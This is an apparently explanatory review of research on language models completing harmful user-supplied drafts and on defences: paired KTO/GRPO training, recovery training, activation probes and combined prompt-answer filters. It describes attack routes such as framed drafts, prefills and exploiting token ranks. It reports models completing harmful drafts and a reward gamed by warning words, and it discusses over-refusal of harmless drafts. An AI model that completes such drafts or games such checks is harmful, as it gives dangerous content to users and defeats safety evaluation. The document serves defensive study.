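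Leaving out details doesn't help much with a manifesto, because a vague call to violence can be as persuasive as a specific one, so the model has to offer something else. When a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, the Model Spec recommends declining and offering to explain how such pamphlets work and how families can counter them. That would help a teacher but be of little use to a novelist who needs the villain's actual words. A reasonable compromise might be to summarize what the manifesto's ending argues without writing it out.

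A threatening letter is the easiest document to redirect, since an angry person often has a legitimate complaint. The model could write a paragraph that states the grievance, sets a deadline and names a lawful next step. The Spec gives a comparable case in which a user wants a roommate advert to exclude white people. The model writes the advert without the exclusion and explains the omission.

The model should tell the user when it makes such changes. A moderator who asked for a threatening paragraph and unknowingly received a polite one could end up with a mislabelled test set. The model should also leave harmful text out rather than put a warning in front of it. The Spec treats a recruitment pamphlet as a violation even if it has a disclaimer.

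OpenAI's current models may not reliably behave this way. The company acknowledged with both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it; Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports this for the 2026 version. GPT-5.2 presumably inherited safe-completion training from GPT-5, but that training doesn't seem to have solved the problem. When Chu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4 Turbo to extend harmful texts, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers far more often.

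The high groundedness scores suggest that some of those answers may have only reworded the user's text, which the Spec can permit. A model that tries to help within limits will also produce more text for a filter to flag than one that refuses. But a model asked to complement and extend a harmful passage has to write new material, and the Spec doesn't allow it to add harmful content.

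## What reduces harmful completions, and at what cost?

The most promising way to reduce harmful completions is to train models on harmful drafts paired with harmless ones. In HarDBench, this led some models to refuse nearly every harmful draft with little loss in ordinary writing, but after one version of the training, two models still completed at least half of the harmful drafts. Researchers have tested most other training methods only on prefills and other attacks. Filters that judge the prompt and the answer together should suit completion requests, but nobody seems to have measured how many harmful completions they catch.

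### Training on harmful and harmless drafts

Kim and colleagues trained models on the 804 harmful drafts outside the HarDBench test set and an equal number of harmless ones. The harmless drafts covered eight subjects, including food, electronics and career advice, and came with similar editing instructions, including the request for missing quantities. A model therefore couldn't learn to refuse based on the editing request alone.

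GPT-4o then completed every draft, harmful or not. Three people checked 80 of the completions, and their judgments matched the expected label 97.4% of the time. The team labelled completions of harmful drafts as bad and stock refusals as good. For harmless drafts they did the reverse, so a finished tofu recipe was good and a refusal was bad.

They used two training methods. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes one labelled response at a time and measures how much more likely the model has become to write it:

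r = log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and "old" refers to the model before this training. KTO then gives the response a value, which training tries to raise:

value = σ(β(r − z)) for a good response, or σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, z is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Kim and colleagues set β to 0.1. If z is 0, raising a refusal's r from 0 to 20 increases its value from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising r by another 20 adds only 0.10. Changing r much more than necessary therefore adds little value.

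Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses answers that the model writes during training. The model answered each prompt eight times, and a simple rule gave each answer +1 or −1. Refusing a harmful draft or completing a harmless one earned +1. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers to a harmful draft are refusals, the group average is −0.5. The refusals get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other answers get −0.6, so training makes refusals more likely. If all eight answers comply, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that draft.

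The table shows the attack success rate on framed drafts, with the change in average writing score in brackets.

| Model | Before training | After KTO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.5% | 5.25% (−1.8%) | 3.0% (+3.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 85.25% | 0% (+4.0%) | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 49.75% (−1.7%) | 16.75% (−3.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 84.25% | 11.75% (−3.5%) | 7.25% (−1.6%) |
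| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.25% | 58.75% (−3.6%) | Not tested |

KTO worked very well on LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, but after KTO training, Qwen3-8B still wrote complete harmful instructions for half the drafts. GRPO did much better on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because it corrects the model's own answers rather than GPT-4o's. But the GRPO runs also used twice the learning rate and two passes through the data instead of one, so the algorithm may not explain all of the improvement.

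Another weakness of GRPO's scoring rule was that it detected refusals by looking for words such as "illegal" and "harmful", so a full set of instructions with a legal warning could earn +1. Among DeepSeek-R1-8B's answers that scored below 5 for harmfulness, the average score was about 2.2 after GRPO and 1.06 after KTO. GRPO produced fewer fully harmful answers from this model than KTO did, but also fewer clean refusals, as one would expect if warnings had earned some of the reward.

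### What the training costs

The writing scores combine four tests of long answers, and percentage changes in them can be misleading because two of the tests use scales that run below zero. Most of LLaMA3-8B's 1.8% loss after KTO comes from HelloBench, where its score fell from −30.9 to −33.9. That counts as a drop of almost 10%, but on the test's original scale from 0 to 1, the score fell from 0.673 to 0.665. The paired training reduces writing quality very little by these measures.

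Models lose far more of their usefulness when training leaves out the harmless drafts. Mistral-7B's writing scores fell by 24% after KTO, and the model refused to finish a manual for an educational circuit board kit. GRPO without harmless drafts cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate to 0.5%, but largely because the model became bad at writing in general. Its average writing score fell by a nominal 474%, mostly because of HelloBench again, where the score on the original scale dropped from 0.78 to 0.26.

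Training on harmless drafts may even improve safety. Without them in the KTO training data, Qwen3-8B completed 69% of the harmful drafts instead of 50%, and DeepSeek-R1-32B completed 75% instead of 59%. But removing them halved the data and therefore the amount of training, which could explain the difference.

Training on direct requests alone did little to reduce harmful completions of framed drafts. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on these drafts stayed at 98.5%, and only LLaMA3-8B improved much, to 59.5%. Training on drafts also had only a modest effect on direct requests. KTO on drafts reduced Mistral-7B's rate on direct requests from 47.5% to 27% and its rate on framed drafts to zero, so direct requests became the more effective attack on that model. Developers should probably train on both kinds of request, but none of the published runs combined them.

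It's also unclear what the models learned. The test drafts had the same author, subjects and editing briefs as the training drafts. When Kim and colleagues reworded the direct requests, the trained models remained safer than the untrained ones, but the team didn't try new editing briefs. A model could do well on HarDBench by refusing whenever a familiar brief appears alongside the name of a weapon or drug.

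The harmless drafts similarly leave it unclear whether the model is overcautious. Cooking and career advice are so unrelated to explosives that a model could pass by reacting to the subject alone. A harder test would include a demolition firm's safety manual or a guide to securing a web server. The training also uses a flat refusal as the correct response to every harmful draft, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training can reward help with the harmless parts.

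### Training refusal in the middle of a sentence

Kim, Park and Choi had much less success with harmful sentences that stop partway. They built 1,000 unfinished requests using three kinds of lead-in, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse them immediately, even when that left the sentence ungrammatical. The training requests came from a different dataset than the test questions, so the model had to generalize to new topics.

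The training mostly failed to reduce harmful completions. With the lead-in that introduces a method, harmful answers became less common and refusals came sooner, but the other lead-ins from the training set showed little improvement. Among the lead-ins that the model hadn't seen, only the one that starts a numbered procedure clearly improved, and several became more dangerous. Complete questions improved more than unfinished ones, although the training used only unfinished ones.

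Kim, Park and Choi think the model learned a shortcut. A distinctive phrase is an easy cue for refusal, but a phrase that introduces an example is a poor one because it appears constantly in harmless writing. The training recipe they describe includes only harmful requests. Adding harmless sentences with the same lead-ins might have trained the model to respond to meaning, as HarDBench's harmless drafts were meant to do.

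The difference in format between training and testing may have added to the problem. Training examples put the unfinished request under an instruction heading and the refusal under a response heading, while the main tests seem to have used raw text without headings.

After the same training, Qwen3-4B refused sooner, but it gave harmful answers more often and the quality of its text fell. Kim, Park and Choi suggest that this model normally reinterprets harmful requests in a safe way, and that training it to apologise interfered with this. If they are right, stock refusals may also suit other Qwen models poorly, which might partly explain why KTO worked less well on Qwen3-8B.

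These results don't really contradict HarDBench's. HarDBench tested framed drafts much like the ones used in its training, while Kim, Park and Choi tested whether the effects of training carried over to unfamiliar prompts. HarDBench's training might look much weaker under that harder test.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training less shallow by adding examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. If bread recipes were forbidden, an example might read, "Cover the dough and leave it to I can't help with this."

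The training minimises

loss = α × E[−log p(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

The first term trains the model to write a refusal r after a harmful request x and h₍≤k₎, the first k tokens of a harmful answer. k is 0 in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions x′ and its own earlier answers y′ to preserve its normal behaviour. α is 0.2, so the harmless examples get most of the weight.

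Just 256 harmful examples reduced the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.1% to 2.8% with a 5-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token prefill. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to everyday instructions, dropped only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and its results in mathematics and programming barely changed.

The random cut-off point may help explain why this worked better than Kim, Park and Choi's training. When the harmful text can stop anywhere in the first 100 tokens, no single phrase signals that a refusal should follow.

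Qi and colleagues didn't test drafts in the user's message. In principle, recovery training should help when a completion request gets the model to start its reply without refusing. For example, if 95% of replies start without a refusal, and training cuts the share of those that turn harmful from 60% to 5%, the overall rate of harmful replies falls from 57% to just under 5%. But the benefit may be smaller when the prompt itself leads to the harmful reply. Against an attack that adds optimised text to the user's request, the same training cut the success rate by only about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

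Long documents are another difficulty. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B on harmful prefills of 500 tokens. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary model almost never refused. But a finished procedure or manifesto can easily run past 500 tokens. Only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions also cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

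### Ranks as well as probabilities

Recovery training can make a harmful continuation very unlikely but still leave it as the model's second choice. For example, a model that has begun a forbidden bread recipe might give a probability of 97% to "I", which starts a refusal, 1% to "rise", which continues the recipe, and less than 1% to each other token. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports that someone who controls how software picks each token can exploit this ranking to get harmful text from models with recovery training.

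The paper's remedy is to match the order of the possible next tokens as well as their probabilities, so that harmful tokens no longer rank near the top. The method does this by penalizing the model during training for attending to the harmful tokens in a prefill. Kwon's experiment similarly reduced harmful content by cutting attention to the prefill, but here the model learns to do this itself. Under the new attack, the method improved the average StrongREJECT score, which combines refusal with how specific and convincing an answer is, by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models.

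That is a best case, and it concerns only prefills. Applying the method to completion requests would be awkward because a model has to attend to a user's document to edit it, summarise it or notice that it's dangerous. Penalising attention to harmful documents might make the model worse at recognising them.

There is some evidence that protection can carry over between prompts and prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models against attacks in the user's prompt, and the training also reduced the average attack success rate with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, so others must have remained well above the average. Recovery training would need to carry over the other way, from prefills to documents in the prompt.

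### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, does not change the model's weights. It relies on the chat-template tokens that open the assistant's reply, where a refusal normally forms. The software pauses generation partway through a reply and inserts those tokens again, as if the model were about to start a new answer. With the harmful text now earlier in its context, the model often refuses.

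In the first of two versions, the software copies the conversation about every 100 tokens, inserts the opening tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the reply. This needs no training, but it depends on how readily the model already refuses.

The second version uses a probe to read the model's activations at the inserted tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each model on about 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. The probes separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations. Activations at the last word of the reply were much less informative, so the inserted tokens seem to gather evidence that is otherwise hard to read.

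The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column gives the average refusal or detection rate over four sets of harmful requests, each with a 500-token prefill. The last column gives false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts, which are written to sound dangerous.

| Method | Harmful replies stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 56% | 12.8% |
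| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 97% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate filter | 93% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate filter | 98% | 8.6% |
| Inserted tokens, looking for a refusal | 87% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens, with a probe | 100% | 0.4% |

The false alarms aren't quite comparable across methods. For the ordinary model and the one with recovery training, they are the model's own refusals of harmless prompts. For the other methods, they seem to include only the alarms raised by the check. A user of the system with a probe would probably still see the model's own refusals of harmless prompts, plus very few caused by the probe.

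The probe is also fast, taking about 25 milliseconds per check however long the reply is, because the software reuses work the model has already done. A separate filter took almost half a second to process a 10,000-token reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested prefills, adversarial prompts and fine-tuned models, but not user-supplied drafts. The adversarial prompts are the closest to completion requests because they also work through the user's message. The probe, run every 25 tokens, cut the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. An attack counted as failed if any check raised an alarm, even if the model had already written some harmful text.

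That delay could matter a great deal for a document with blanks, because a list of the bread recipe's missing quantities takes only about 20 tokens and the model could finish it before the first check. An operator would have to hold back short replies and run one more check at the end. The method also needs an operator who controls the software and can read the model's activations. Anyone running an open model at home can leave the checks out, whereas training at least changes the model they download. The same limit applies to steering a model's attention heads as it writes.

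### Telling the model to be careful

A developer can also add a safety instruction to the prompt, which requires no training. Kim and colleagues placed a general reminder before and after the user's message, telling the model to answer responsibly and avoid harmful content. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Direct request | Direct request with reminder | Framed draft | Framed draft with reminder |
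|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.75% | 0% | 80.5% | 2.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.5% | 22.5% | 85.25% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.25% | 1.25% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 27.0% | 23.0% | 84.25% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 37.75% | 16.25% | 96.25% | 90.5% |

With the reminder, Qwen3-8B gave almost no fully harmful answers to direct requests, but it still gave them for almost half of the framed drafts. The reminder still did slightly better on those drafts than KTO training had. It made little difference to how Mistral-7B and both DeepSeek models handled drafts. These models may not have applied a general warning about harmful content to an editing task.

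The reminder seemed to work on LLaMA3-8B, but it made the model's writing much worse. Its average score fell by a nominal 122%. The scales again exaggerate the loss, but on WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, its score still dropped from about 6.5 to 2.9 out of 10. The model had probably become wary of harmless requests too. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek models lost between 11% and 19%. Only Mistral-7B, which the reminder hardly affected, wrote slightly better with it.

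A more specific instruction may work better. Chu and colleagues told models to carry out a safety check before translating hateful texts, which substantially reduced harmful responses. Their instruction directed the model's attention to the danger in the user's material, which HarDBench's reminder did not mention. All 94 texts in this experiment were hateful, so it didn't measure how often the check would block harmless ones. They also didn't test the instruction on requests to extend a text. A model might miss the danger in a draft more easily than in an openly hateful paragraph, or recognise the danger and edit the draft anyway, as GPT-4o did.

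### Filters that judge the prompt and the answer together

A filter is a separate program, usually another model, that can block a prompt before the assistant answers it or an answer before the user receives it. Filters that check only prompts do badly on drafts. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 22% of HarDBench's framed drafts. If a service had blocked those, GPT-4o would still have given fully harmful answers to about three-quarters of the test set.

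A filter that checks only answers can miss harmful completions, because a bare list of missing quantities looks harmless without the template it completes. A filter that checks the prompt and answer together avoids this problem. It can also distinguish a reply that finishes a manifesto from one that explains it to a teacher, while a filter that blocks any prompt containing the manifesto would stop both replies.

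The best evidence for combining prompt and answer filters comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of protecting Claude models from questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system used one filter for prompts and another for answers. Attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless when read without the prompt. The newer system used a single filter that assessed the prompt, then reread the conversation as the answer grew and could stop the answer partway.

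Paid testers looked for methods that would get detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 against the older system in 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand, and two against the newer one in 226,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. A later system that also judged prompt and answer together had almost the same rate as the newer one, with five successful methods in 569,000 queries, which makes the improvement more believable.

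The first combined filter needed about 50% more computing power than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing power needed by running a lightweight filter on every conversation and sending only suspicious ones to a more demanding filter. In their final system, the lightweight filter is a probe on the assistant's own activations, and both stages together use less than a fortieth as much computing power as the first combined filter. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. After 1,700 hours of testing, nobody had found a single method that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

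The probe's training seems well suited to unfinished documents in one respect, because it lets the probe score the early part of a reply as harmless and a later part as harmful. This is necessary when a procedure becomes dangerous only once the last quantity appears. But the training also averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, to avoid false alarms from a single odd token. A missing number of two or three tokens might therefore affect the average less than a paragraph of instructions would.

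None of this tested how well the filters handle completion requests, and the rate of flagged conversations may be low because the subject is narrow. Far more people write angry letters or violent fiction than ask about nerve agents, so a filter for abusive letters would have to make far more close decisions and would probably block more people by mistake.

Filters can be unreliable even when they read both sides of a conversation. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) tested OpenAI's filter on prompts and answers separately, and Llama Guard on the two together. Both filters helped somewhat, but attacks in which another model keeps rewording the request still succeeded more than half the time. The paper recommends examining flagged requests more closely instead of blocking them all, which would also turn away harmless users. Anthropic's first filter, which takes little compute,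 works in much the same way.

Chu and colleagues found that documents mixing harmful and harmless material are even harder for filters to detect. To handle completion requests, a combined filter would also need training examples labeled according to what the assistant added. If every conversation containing a harmful document is labeled harmful, the filter will learn to block a moderator who wants a summary as well as someone who wants the missing step. HarDBench's drafts and completions could supply some of these examples, and its harmless drafts would help measure false alarms.
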